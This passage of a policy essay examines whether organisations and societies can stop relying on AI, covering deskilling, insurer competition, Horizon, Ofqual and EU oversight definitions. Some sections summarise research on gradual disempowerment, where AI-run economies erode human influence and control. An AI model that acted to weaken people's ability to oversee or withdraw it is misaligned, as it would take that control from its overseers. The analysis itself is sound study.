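Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. More plausibly, people who had received instant answers had missed some practice and were less inclined to make an effort. Participants received the same pay however well they did, so they had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could accumulate with daily use, but their trials didn't test this.

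An organisation that wants to stop using AI needs to know whether its staff can't do the work without it or don't want to. Training won't help a caseworker who knows how to decide a claim but resents spending 48 minutes on it. She may need a lower daily target, better pay, or a convincing reason for the change. A caseworker who can't decide the claim correctly needs training, even if his target is lowered.

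The office can check whether each reviewer has lost the skill by repeating its test on ten closed claims, with no time limit and with both reviewers paid for all the time they take. A reviewer who then gets nine of the ten right probably still has the skill. The test should follow a few days of practice, because someone who is only rusty may look incapable at first.

A person who always refuses to work without AI gets no practice working without it, and can eventually lose the ability. Sometimes the employer requires AI use, as with the Pentagon team whose members must run all their work through AI at least once.

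### Which abilities to keep

No organisation can preserve every skill, and some are not worth preserving. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as examining the areas of the bowel that are hardest to see. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, working badly or misleading them.

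The idea of governable dependence in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* rests on a similar view. It means dependence that people can observe and that leaves them with the abilities their role requires. Reviewers at the benefits office could let the system add up payslips for the rest of their careers, but they would still need to be able to judge whether a couple live together, because they have to overrule the system when it gets this wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest making the dependence observable by auditing performance with AI and without it separately.

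Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, suggested to Communications of the ACM that everyone should keep certain abilities, including verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. These would help a reviewer notice a bad decision, but deciding a claim from the beginning also takes knowledge of the rules and experience of interviewing claimants.

The skills a role requires also depend on whether the organisation intends to be able to stop using the AI system. Reviewers need to recognise errors to correct the system, but if the office expects them to replace it, they must also be able to decide whole claims at a reasonable pace, and some must be able to teach. Governable dependence concerns what each person can do, so the office could achieve it for all 40 reviewers and still have no one to decide most of the day's claims without the system.

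## When a whole sector or society relies on AI

A benefits office has no competitors, so it can take 17 months to stop using AI without losing its claimants to another office. Because companies do have competitors, an insurer that has kept all its claims handlers, manuals and old software may still be unable to afford to go back to them while its rivals use AI.

### Outcomes that nobody can override

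Suppose ten insurers sell home insurance in a river valley, and each sets its prices with an AI system. Flood losses are rising, so every system quotes prices that cover them. Each insurer has a trained reviewer who can override a quote, and sometimes one does, for a house on a hill. Within three years most households in the valley can't afford insurance, banks stop lending on the houses, and families who want to leave can't sell.

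None of the ten systems made a mistake. An override changes one output, but the valley's decline resulted from thousands of outputs across ten companies. A reviewer who cut every price would have ruined her employer, and the other nine insurers would have carried on as before. A government could step in, but only by making a new policy, which can take years. Human underwriters could produce the same result. Britain has subsidised flood cover since 2016, through a scheme called Flood Re, because insurance for some homes had become too expensive. With AI, though, fewer people inside the companies can notice the pattern.

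### Why neither of two firms exits alone

Suppose a country has only two home insurers, Alder and Birch. Each has 100,000 customers and makes £100 a year on each, or £10 million in total. AI would cut the cost of handling claims by £30 per customer. If both insurers use it, competition makes both cut their prices by £30, so they keep their customers and still make £100 on each. If only one uses it, its lower price attracts 40,000 of the other's customers.

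Suppose an insurer that uses AI lets its claims handlers go. If the AI then fails for several weeks, the insurer loses £20 million. This happens one year in ten, so it costs an average of £2 million a year. The table gives each firm's average yearly profit in millions of pounds, with Alder's first.

| | Birch uses AI | Birch exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder uses AI | 8, 8 | 12, 6 |
| Alder exits | 6, 12 | 10, 10 |

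If two firms, Alder and Birch, both use AI, each makes £8 million. If both stopped, each would make £10 million, so both would accept a joint exit. But if Alder exits alone, its profit falls to £6 million, and if Birch has already exited, Alder can make £12 million by going back to AI. Using AI is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does. The same is true for Birch, so both use it and each makes £8 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

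Alder can therefore depend on AI even with a perfect fallback. If it rehired its claims handlers tomorrow and they did the work well, it would still lose 40,000 customers.

The result depends on how many customers leave. If fewer than 20,000 left, Alder would make more than £8 million after exiting alone, and Birch would then do better by exiting too. A private hospital whose patients care more about trust than price might be in this position.

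Two firms that compete year after year may also do better than the table suggests, because Alder can exit and threaten to return to AI if Birch doesn't follow. The threat works less well among 50 insurers, who can't easily watch each other. A written agreement to exit would probably break competition law. There is some reason for that, because a joint exit earns the two firms £4 million a year between them but costs their 200,000 customers £6 million in higher prices. The country gains only if AI failures also cost customers more than £2 million a year, for example because families wait months for the money to repair a roof.

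### A rule that binds both

A government can weigh the customers' losses and then change the payoffs. In the table, using AI instead of exiting earns an insurer an extra £2 million whatever its rival does, so a penalty averaging more than £2 million makes exit the better choice. If inspectors catch an offender one year in four, the fine has to be more than £8 million. A £12 million fine would cost an offender £3 million on average.

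| | Birch uses AI | Birch exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder uses AI | 5, 5 | 9, 6 |
| Alder exits | 6, 9 | 10, 10 |

Alder now makes more by exiting whether or not Birch does, so it no longer has to trust Birch. Without the rule, the same exit would have cost Alder £2 million a year.

The rule works only if inspectors can find offenders, but a refusal letter written by AI can look like one written by a person. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that without verification, each side in an agreement to halt AI development would fear the other's secret work and carry on. They are writing about rival militaries, which want the capabilities that a halt would forbid. Insurers should be easier to control, because a regulator can demand their records.

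The rule also doesn't cover insurers based abroad. If they can sell in the country while using AI, Alder and Birch again face the situation in the first table, now with a new rival. To prevent this, the government would have to apply the rule to every insurer that sells there, or persuade other governments to adopt it.

### How human influence could erode

The insurers in the valley needed the homeowners' money, so they had to give them some attention. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of people's influence over society comes from being needed in this way.

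People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without human work and thought, and so must serve people at least well enough to keep them working. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and how they spend it determines much of what companies produce.

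If AI does more of the work, workers receive a smaller share of income and have less influence as customers. The government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that run AI, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can act more independently of their citizens because they need less from them. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind companies that don't, much as Alder does when it exits alone.

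AI systems could together leave people with less influence even if none of them malfunctioned. One might choose the best job applicant, another might collect the right amount of tax, and a third might write a persuasive letter to a legislator. A reviewer who checked any one of them would find nothing to override. UNESCO says that ceding control to AI remains a human decision, but in this case nobody would have decided to cede control across society as a whole.

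Fixing a problem in one part of society can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

They also describe how a society could lose its fallback before it adopts AI at all. If people expect AI to take over claims handling, fewer train as claims handlers, and companies stop paying for the training. A student who chooses another career in 2026 won't be an experienced claims handler in 2031, even if the AI system turns out badly and nobody buys it.

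Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. This is the same problem the insurers face, but among countries instead of firms.

This is a theoretical argument, and nobody has yet measured the loss of influence it describes. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Labour's share of income stayed near 60% through a century of new machines, so a sceptic can expect the same with AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about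 how much human work AI will eventually be able to replace.

### Whether society could still disentangle itself

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this process could end. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions would fall behind. Once business moves at the speed of AI, the remaining companies would need more AI to keep up, and people would lose the skills they need to take the work back. Eventually, they write, essential infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse". They compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs.

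The comparison with power grids is less alarming than it sounds, because engineers still control the grid even though modern societies can't do without electricity. They can disconnect a faulty power station, replace coal with wind, and cut off one district to prevent a wider blackout. So people can depend on a technology and still control it, provided that they understand it and can change its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI would be different because AI-run operations would become too fast and complex for people to follow.

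Their off switch would also stop AI use suddenly rather than end reliance on it gradually. Like the benefits office, a society that couldn't survive a sudden halt might still manage a planned exit, perhaps over 20 years, if it kept enough skilled people to teach the others. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how long disentangling would take or what it would cost, so their "cannot" is only a forecast.

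The strategy they recommend could also deepen the problem they describe. They urge states to stay competitive by adopting AI in their weapons and economies, since a force without it would be outmatched. They want people to keep meaningful control of military AI, but even with that control, armed forces would still rely on it.

### What a panel of experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may then revise their answers.

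"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity over the following five years, but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most. Only experts who knew a risk well rated its severity, but all of them could name it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about harms the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not the loss of the ability to work without AI. The five-year limit would also lower the score of any harm that builds up slowly.

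The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, with a median score of 4 out of 5. However, the study defined the risk mainly as individual users trusting AI too much or becoming attached to it. A hospital would barely fit this definition if its doctors were all properly sceptical of AI but it had no other way to read its scans.

Some of the experts' written comments come closer to addressing whether people could stop relying on AI. One wrote that overreliance would be "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". Another, writing about the loss of human control, expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they couldn't "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. Saeri and colleagues chose comments they considered representative, but each is one anonymous person's opinion. They didn't ask the 272 experts to rate whether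 reliance on AI can be reversed, so the comments can't be taken as the panel's view.

The panel did place competition between AI developers among the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues explain this with the same logic as the insurers' table. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the whole burden of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit.

### Resistance and substitutes

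Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline, such as those of Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, leave out how societies react. He thinks they include the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose work or freedom form unions, parties and protest movements, and these can change how a technology spreads. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

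He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and politics, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds. If one of them kept more people in work, it would have teachers and working procedures that others could use later. This assumes that the slower region can withstand competition, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that it can't.

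The objection is fair but limited. Kulveit and colleagues do mention strikes and protest, though they mostly explain why AI would weaken them. Jedlička's own examples are mixed. He admits that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, expects some people to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it, and discusses how early choices can lock in a technology. He concludes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he doesn't say under what conditions resistance would succeed.

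Timing is probably the most important of those conditions. A writers' strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs writers. People who resist early can still withhold something that companies and governments want, but once AI has taken over the work, they have only their votes and numbers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to count for less.

Current adoption suggests there is still time before the whole economy relies on AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 22% of firms reported using AI in mid-2026, so the other 78% or so have no reported reliance to end.

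That figure is a poor measure of dependence, however. A plumber who uses a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a bank that approves every loan with AI. A shop that uses no AI may still take card payments through a company whose AI decides which ones to block. If a few such companies couldn't work without AI, losing it would also affect thousands of firms that reported not using it.

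Organizations that give up AI can also keep using ordinary software rather than go back to paper. An insurer, for example, could use software that follows fixed rules and leave people only the claims that need judgment. It could even use AI to write that software and update its manuals before switching the AI off. This would cut the number of people it needed, although someone would have to understand the new programs well enough to maintain them.

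### How countries gave up CFCs

Researchers call the deliberate removal of an established technology "exnovation". The organisation scholar John Kimberly introduced the term in 1981 to describe an organisation dropping an innovation it has invested in. More recently, Peter Stegmaier, Stefan Kuhlmann and others have studied how governments can end whole technical systems, under the name "discontinuation governance". A recurring lesson of this research is that promoting a new technology doesn't reliably get rid of the old one, so governments usually also have to withdraw the old one, for example by setting an end date or cutting off subsidies.

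The best-known completed case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 without waiting for a treaty. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives, such as pump sprays, so the country could stop using them alone at little cost.

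Refrigeration was harder and required coordination. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production and use by half, and soon moved to a full phase-out. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which changed countries' incentives as the fine does for Alder and Birch. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions made joining the better choice for each country once enough others had joined.

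This was a true exit from CFCs because people kept their refrigerators, but manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments then had to negotiate limits on both. An insurer that replaces a biased AI system with a slightly less biased one would be making a similar move.

| What helped to end CFCs | Whether AI meets the condition |
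| --- | --- |
| Substitutes that did the same job | For some tasks, through ordinary software and trained staff |
| Few producers, whom governments could find | Partly: few companies build the most advanced models, but some release models that anyone can copy |
| Exemptions and deadlines for each use | Yes, since governments could treat insurance and medicine separately |
| A penalty for staying out | Possibly, through access to markets or to AI chips |
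| Violations that outsiders could detect | Rarely |
| Broad agreement on the harm | No |

Detecting violations made a practical difference to the ban on the gas CFC-11. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the gas had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Air samples can't show whether an insurer in another country is using AI to refuse claims. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips, as governments track uranium, to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. But a chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to decide insurance claims or forecast the weather.

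Countries would find it even harder to agree on the harm. CFCs did the same damage wherever they were released, so every country gained when any other country cut its use. Much of the harm from depending on AI would fall on the society that depends on it, and many uses of AI benefit people, so few governments would want a treaty to end AI use.

Phasing out CFCs became easier over time because chemical companies could develop new refrigerants while still selling the old ones. In claims handling, the main substitute for AI is trained people, and each year that insurers don't hire, there are fewer of them and ending reliance on AI gets harder.

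## Whether the power to override every output makes reliance reversible

If its staff can overrule anything an AI system produces, an organisation seems able to stop relying on the system whenever it likes, because it need only overrule everything. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. An authorised person can override any output of the system.
2. So the organisation can override all the outputs together.
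3. Overriding all the outputs amounts to ending reliance on the system.
4. So the organisation can reverse its reliance whenever it chooses.

The benefits office meets the starting condition, since any of its 40 reviewers can change any of the day's 3,000 decisions. But the office would need 17 months to replace the system without leaving claimants waiting. The conclusion is false for this office, so at least one step between the starting condition and the conclusion must be wrong.

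### Any one output and all of them

The benefits office can override any one AI output, but not all of them at once, because it has only enough reviewer time for the overrides it expects. Banks similarly keep only enough cash for the withdrawals they expect, so any one customer can withdraw all her savings today, but if all the customers try, the bank closes.

Let n be the number of outputs a day, c the time a reviewer takes to check one, d the time it takes to decide one afresh, and H the reviewers' total working time. After checking everything, they have H − nc left. They can override any single output of their choice if

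H − nc ≥ d

but to decide every case themselves, even if they skip the checks, they need

H ≥ nd

At the benefits office, overriding one output takes 48 minutes, and the reviewers have 70 hours to spare after the checks. Deciding every claim takes 2,400 hours, and they have only 320. Logicians would call it a quantifier shift to conclude that the reviewers can override every output on the same day because they can override any given one.

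The office can't solve this by working through the claims in order. At the old pace of 400 a day, the reviewers would need seven and a half days to finish one day's claims, and another 22,500 would arrive in that time.

Some overrides also lose their effect when everybody makes them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the second group, about two-thirds of the total, received most of the money and could apply for the widest range of help. A clerk who moved one woman from the third group to the second gave her an advantage. If every clerk had moved everyone into the second group, the job centres' budget would have stayed the same, and being in that group would no longer have been an advantage.

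When Britain tried to undo the Horizon scandal, it found that it could correct any single case but couldn't correct all of them one at a time. Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post offices, introduced across its branches in 2000. Software faults made some branches' accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office and public prosecutors used those figures to prosecute the postmasters who ran the branches for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

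Each convicted postmaster could appeal, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. But the government explained in its notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* that separate appeals would never clear everyone. Many postmasters had lost faith in the courts and wouldn't appeal, and in many cases the evidence that a conviction was unsafe no longer existed.

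Parliament therefore quashed the convictions as a group. The government's *Post Office (Horizon) Convictions Quashed* (2024) announced that hundreds were quashed on 24 May 2024. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* covered dishonesty offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and December 2018 at post offices that used Horizon. It left out anyone whose appeal the Court of Appeal had already dismissed or declined to hear. It also didn't apply in Scotland, where the Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Bill* (2024) became law three weeks later. Overriding the convictions together required legislation instead of court rulings, and a rule that ignored the details of each case.

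### What replaces an overridden output

Parliament could quash hundreds of convictions in a day because it didn't have to replace them with anything. Nobody had to work out what a branch's accounts should have shown in 2004. But an overridden decision on a benefits claim has to be replaced with a new one.

The four-step argument sounds convincing because it shifts between two meanings of "override", ignoring an output and replacing it. Neither meaning makes it true both that the benefits office can override all its outputs together and that doing so would end its reliance. If overriding means ignoring, the office can override them all, because the manager can tell everyone to disregard the system from tomorrow. But that only halts the system, and 3,000 claimants a day get no answer. If it means replacing each output with a person's own decision, overriding everything would come close to ending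 reliance, but 40 people can't do it.

A defender of the argument might point out that the ministry could replace the outputs in bulk, as Parliament did. Ordering the office to grant every claim would take one line in the payment program and override all the refusals at once, but the office would stop doing its job, which is to find out who is entitled to benefits. If 600 of the 3,000 daily claims deserve refusal and an award is worth £400 a month, each day of granting everything would also add £240,000 to the monthly bill.

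A bulk rule works better when going without the outputs does little harm. If an AI system picks out people to investigate for fraud, the office can drop all the proposed investigations without having to make other decisions in their place. Some real fraud will go unpunished, but the office may accept that for a while. A bulk rule also suits work that can wait. For example, the ministry could extend every award due for renewal by six months. For functions like these, the power to override every output comes close to the power to end reliance on the AI, at least until the fraud or the overdue renewals build up.

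A claims office with enough staff to replace every AI decision might still rely on AI. Besides deciding claims, the system reads the payslips, puts the claims in order, drafts the letters, and picks out files that look suspicious, but the reviewer can override only the decision. A caseworker who rejects the system's decision on every claim, but works out her own from its summary of the payslips, would be stuck if the system disappeared.

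### When the power exists and who holds it

Being able to override an AI's output today is also little evidence that an organization could stop relying on the AI later. In its first week with the AI system, the benefits office could have gone back to its caseworkers at once. Some years later, going back would take 17 months. The reviewers had the same power to change a decision throughout, so that power can't be what made an early exit possible.

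Calling reliance "reversible" means little without saying when. An office that can go back to working without AI in the first week may be unable to by the fifth year, even if its manager said at the start that it always could.

The power to override an output and the power to end reliance on AI also belong to different people. Ending reliance requires a recruitment budget, the right to end a contract and sometimes a change in the law, and reviewers control none of these. Giving 40 reviewers the power to override outputs therefore doesn't give their office the power to stop relying on AI, just as 40 bus drivers who can each choose to stop at a red light can't together close a bus route.

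The authority to remove an AI system also doesn't automatically include the power to override its individual outputs. A minister can often abolish a system by changing a rule, but has no authority to open one woman's file and increase her award. A claimant who was wrongly refused needs someone with the authority to review her case, but if the system is wrong in general, she needs someone with the authority to remove it, who may never have seen a claim.

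### Five systems

Neither the power to override a system nor the power to stop using it guarantees the other. People can override some existing systems that they cannot give up, and can give up others that they cannot override.

| | Users can end their reliance on the system | Users can't end it at acceptable cost and in acceptable time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People can override its outputs** | England's 2020 exam grading model | The Post Office's Horizon system |
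| **People can't override its outputs in practice** | Poland's profiling of the unemployed; a small firm's spam filter | An aircraft that can't fly without its flight computers |

Only the spam filter is AI in the usual sense, since most modern filters learn from examples. Horizon is accounting software, the Polish system added up points according to fixed rules, the English model was a statistical formula, and an aircraft's flight computers follow equations that engineers wrote. These other systems are still good tests of the argument, because none of its four steps depends on how a machine produces its outputs. But they may make ending reliance look easier than it would be with AI. Anyone with the Polish scoring rules could have worked out a person's score by hand, whereas nobody could work out a large language model's output that way.

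In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. Its model then set most grades from the ranking and the school's results in earlier years. Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades.

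After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Students received the teacher's grade, or the model's grade if that was higher, which left about 2% of the model's A-level grades in place. The government could override the rest at once and stop using the model because Ofqual already had a teacher's grade to replace each one. It had these grades because the model had needed teachers' judgments as an input.

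The replacement caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 28% to about 38%, many more students than usual met the conditions of their university offers, and the government had to lift its cap on student numbers. Raising one student's grade would not have caused these problems. Most people preferred this result to the model's, so it makes sense to count it as a successful exit from reliance on the model. But a reader who thinks the grades had lost their meaning could fairly say that grading was no longer done acceptably.

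More than two years after Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, Britain's post offices still use the system, which Fujitsu has supplied under a contract from July 1999. *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives Post Office's reasons for not leaving when the contract was due to end in March 2026. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. No product on the market would meet all of Post Office's needs without significant further development. Post Office therefore bought another year for £41 million and warned that it might need 6 to 12 months more.

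The Post Office had already failed to move the services to a new cloud provider. BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* quotes it as saying that the transfer had created problems it "could not economically and technically overcome". The Post Office was defending contract extensions at the time, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the cost suggests that the difficulty was real. The Post Office puts the contract's original value at about £847 million and its value after the latest extension at £2.479 billion.

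According to Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the consulting firm Accenture is taking over the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu and building the back end of a new system, and OneView Commerce will supply the software that branches use at the counter. Post Office will introduce the new system in phases and hasn't published a final date. Accenture's takeover changes the supplier, but the branches will still depend on Horizon.

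Horizon fits its place in the table only loosely. Parliament reversed court decisions that had relied on Horizon's figures, in some cases two decades late, but the accounts themselves stayed as they were. Postmasters could not override a false shortfall when it appeared, because the Post Office made them pay it. The benefits office is a clearer example, though an invented one. Horizon still shows that a country can cancel hundreds of consequences of a system's outputs, spend around £1.5 billion on compensation, and go on using the system every day. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports the compensation figure.

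Poland's system for profiling unemployed people used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, such as age and gender, came from registration, and clerks entered the rest during an interview. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks could accept or change the group the system assigned, but that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics. Later research put the share below 4%.

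The low rate alone doesn't show that clerks deferred to the system, but other evidence suggests they often did. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They had to give reasons for disagreeing with the computer but not for agreeing with it. At some job centres the score was just one part of a wider assessment, but AlgorithmWatch describes the computer as the "ultimate decision-maker" in many areas.

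Other people ended the system, and the clerks' overrides did not contribute. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to get details of the system and published the interview questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then proposed an amendment to abolish the system by December 2019.

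The court's objection would have applied even if every person had been put in the right group. Poland could easily stop using the system because the clerks were still there, they already interviewed each unemployed person, and few of them would miss the scores. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Ending use of the system did little for people it had already put in the wrong group. Someone placed in the third group in 2015, where job centres offered little help, might have waited four years for the change, while an attentive clerk with enough time could have helped her in an afternoon.

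Suppose a firm of 20 people uses a filter that blocks junk email before it reaches anyone's inbox. Nobody reviews each blocked message, so if the filter rejects a real order from a customer, nobody knows there was anything to override. Yet the firm can stop using the filter this afternoon. If each employee then receives 30 junk messages a day and takes three seconds to delete each one, the firm loses a total of half an hour of work a day.

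The answer depends on volume. If each employee received 1,000 junk messages a day and spent 50 minutes deleting them, the firm would probably decide that it couldn't manage without the filter. Some junk messages are also attempts to steal passwords, so even at 30 a day, rare mistakes by employees could make it expensive to stop using the filter. The same filter, with the same lack of review, can therefore belong in either column of the table.

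The Grumman X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, had wings that pointed forward instead of back. This made it agile but so unstable that it would have gone out of control almost immediately without its computers, which adjusted its control surfaces up to 40 times a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, enough time for the computers to make up to eight adjustments. The pilot chose where to go but couldn't review an adjustment, let alone replace it with a better one.

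The engineers fitted three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. The backups had to be machines too, because no person could do the work. The US government, however, had plenty of other aircraft to fly. Whether anyone can stop relying on the computers therefore depends on whether the function is flying this aircraft or flying in general. Similarly, the benefits office might be unable to decide claims without AI, even though the country could pay everyone a flat sum instead.

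### When overriding helps to keep an exit open

Someone defending the argument still has two good replies. One is that overriding takes judgment, so people who override outputs stay in practice and could take the work back. This is true of some overrides, such as when a reviewer throws out a refusal, phones the claimant and decides the claim from the beginning, as the old caseworkers did. But correcting a misread date gives a reviewer almost no practice at deciding claims.

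How much practice reviewers get also matters. Each reviewer at the benefits office has time for only about two full decisions a day, compared with ten for each of the old caseworkers. If the reviewers changed outputs as seldom as Polish clerks did in the early statistics, they would make fewer than 30 changes a day in total, and some of those would only correct dates. Reviewers also get less practice from correcting errors as the system improves. If it made only ten mistakes a day, each reviewer would see one about every four days.

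Overriding outputs gives reviewers uneven practice. They override the errors they can see, so they become familiar with misread payslips but rarely decide the claims that the system handles without visible errors. Those claims are most of what they would have to decide if the system stopped.

The reply is stronger if an office schedules practice instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose that each day every reviewer decides one randomly chosen claim before seeing the system's answer. This takes 32 hours a day in total, almost half of the 70 spare hours, and leaves time for about 47 full decisions on claims where a reviewer disagrees with the system. Everyone, including recruits who have never worked without the system, would then regularly decide an ordinary claim from the beginning. Whether one claim a day is enough to keep the skill is unknown.

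Practice of this kind doesn't supply the other 335 people the office would need, but it does keep enough experienced reviewers to train them. Frequent, thorough overriding can therefore keep a planned exit possible, though it helps very little if an office loses the system overnight.

The other reply is that the order of the work matters. If people decide first and AI only checks, the power to override every output is nearly the same as the power to end reliance on AI. Suppose 300 caseworkers decide all 3,000 claims at the old pace, and an AI system then compares each decision with the file and marks 150 of them for a second look. A caseworker who disagrees with a mark ignores it, and her decision stands. If the office ignores every mark, or if the system fails, 3,000 decisions still go out that day.

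In this arrangement all four steps of the argument hold. Ignoring an output is the same as replacing it, because a person has already decided each case. England's exam grades had the same structure, although Ofqual used its model to overrule teachers, not to check them. But if 60 of the 150 marks a day were correct and the office stopped using the AI, 60 more wrong decisions a day would reach claimants, or 2% of the total, and the ministry would have to find that acceptable.

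The reply holds only while people do the whole task on every case before they see the AI's answer. It also requires the office to keep enough staff to do so and to accept no more claims than they can decide. Such an office gains accuracy but saves no labour, since it employs 300 caseworkers and pays for the software as well. Most of the dependence in the benefits office came from saving labour, so an office that wants those savings can't also stop using the AI this easily.

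People may also become less careful when they know a machine will check their work. If a caseworker stops adding up payslips because the system always catches a wrong total, then when the system stops, the office will make the same number of decisions but more than the 60 extra mistakes it expected.

Breast cancer screening shows how an organisation can come to need an AI check. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A clinic that adds AI as a third reader can drop it without changing anything else. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that began in 2021, an AI system instead scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists could still disagree with the AI about any mammogram they read. But if a clinic adopted this method and reduced its staff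 to match, going back to two readers for every mammogram would take almost 80% more readings than its remaining radiologists were doing.

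## Why governance documents mistake one for the other

People who can override an AI system's outputs can't necessarily stop relying on it, unless they already do the whole task themselves. Yet guidelines, laws and company policies often mention the two powers together. Very few authors argue outright that one gives the other. More often they describe the power to override, call it control or command, and leave readers to assume that it includes the power to end reliance.

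### "Human-in-command"

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Commission welcomed them the same day, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) restates the guidelines' definitions of three kinds of human oversight.

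With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the Commission considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in use. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, "including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact", and decide when and how to use it "in any particular situation". The Commission's examples of such decisions include not using the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep, and making sure they can override a decision.

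Under the definition, people oversee a system's effects on a whole society but have powers only over single situations. Suppose the manager of the benefits office notices that landlords now plan around its two-day answers and that the local college has closed its course for caseworkers. She is overseeing the system's economic and societal impact, as the definition describes. She can take a claim away from the system or let reviewers overrule it more freely, but neither would reopen the course.

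The definition could be read more generously, since deciding "when and how" to use a system could include deciding never to use it again, and the Commission gives its examples only as things that command "can include". Even on that reading, the definition covers only the decision to stop, not the staff, skills and records that would make stopping bearable.

The experts did consider those things elsewhere. Under robustness, they asked for a fallback plan, such as switching to a rule-based procedure or asking a human operator before continuing. In their list of questions for organisations, they also asked whether a system might cause job losses or deskilling. A manager working through the list could therefore record under one heading that she is in command of the system, and under another that her staff are losing the skills to do its work.

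### What reached the AI Act

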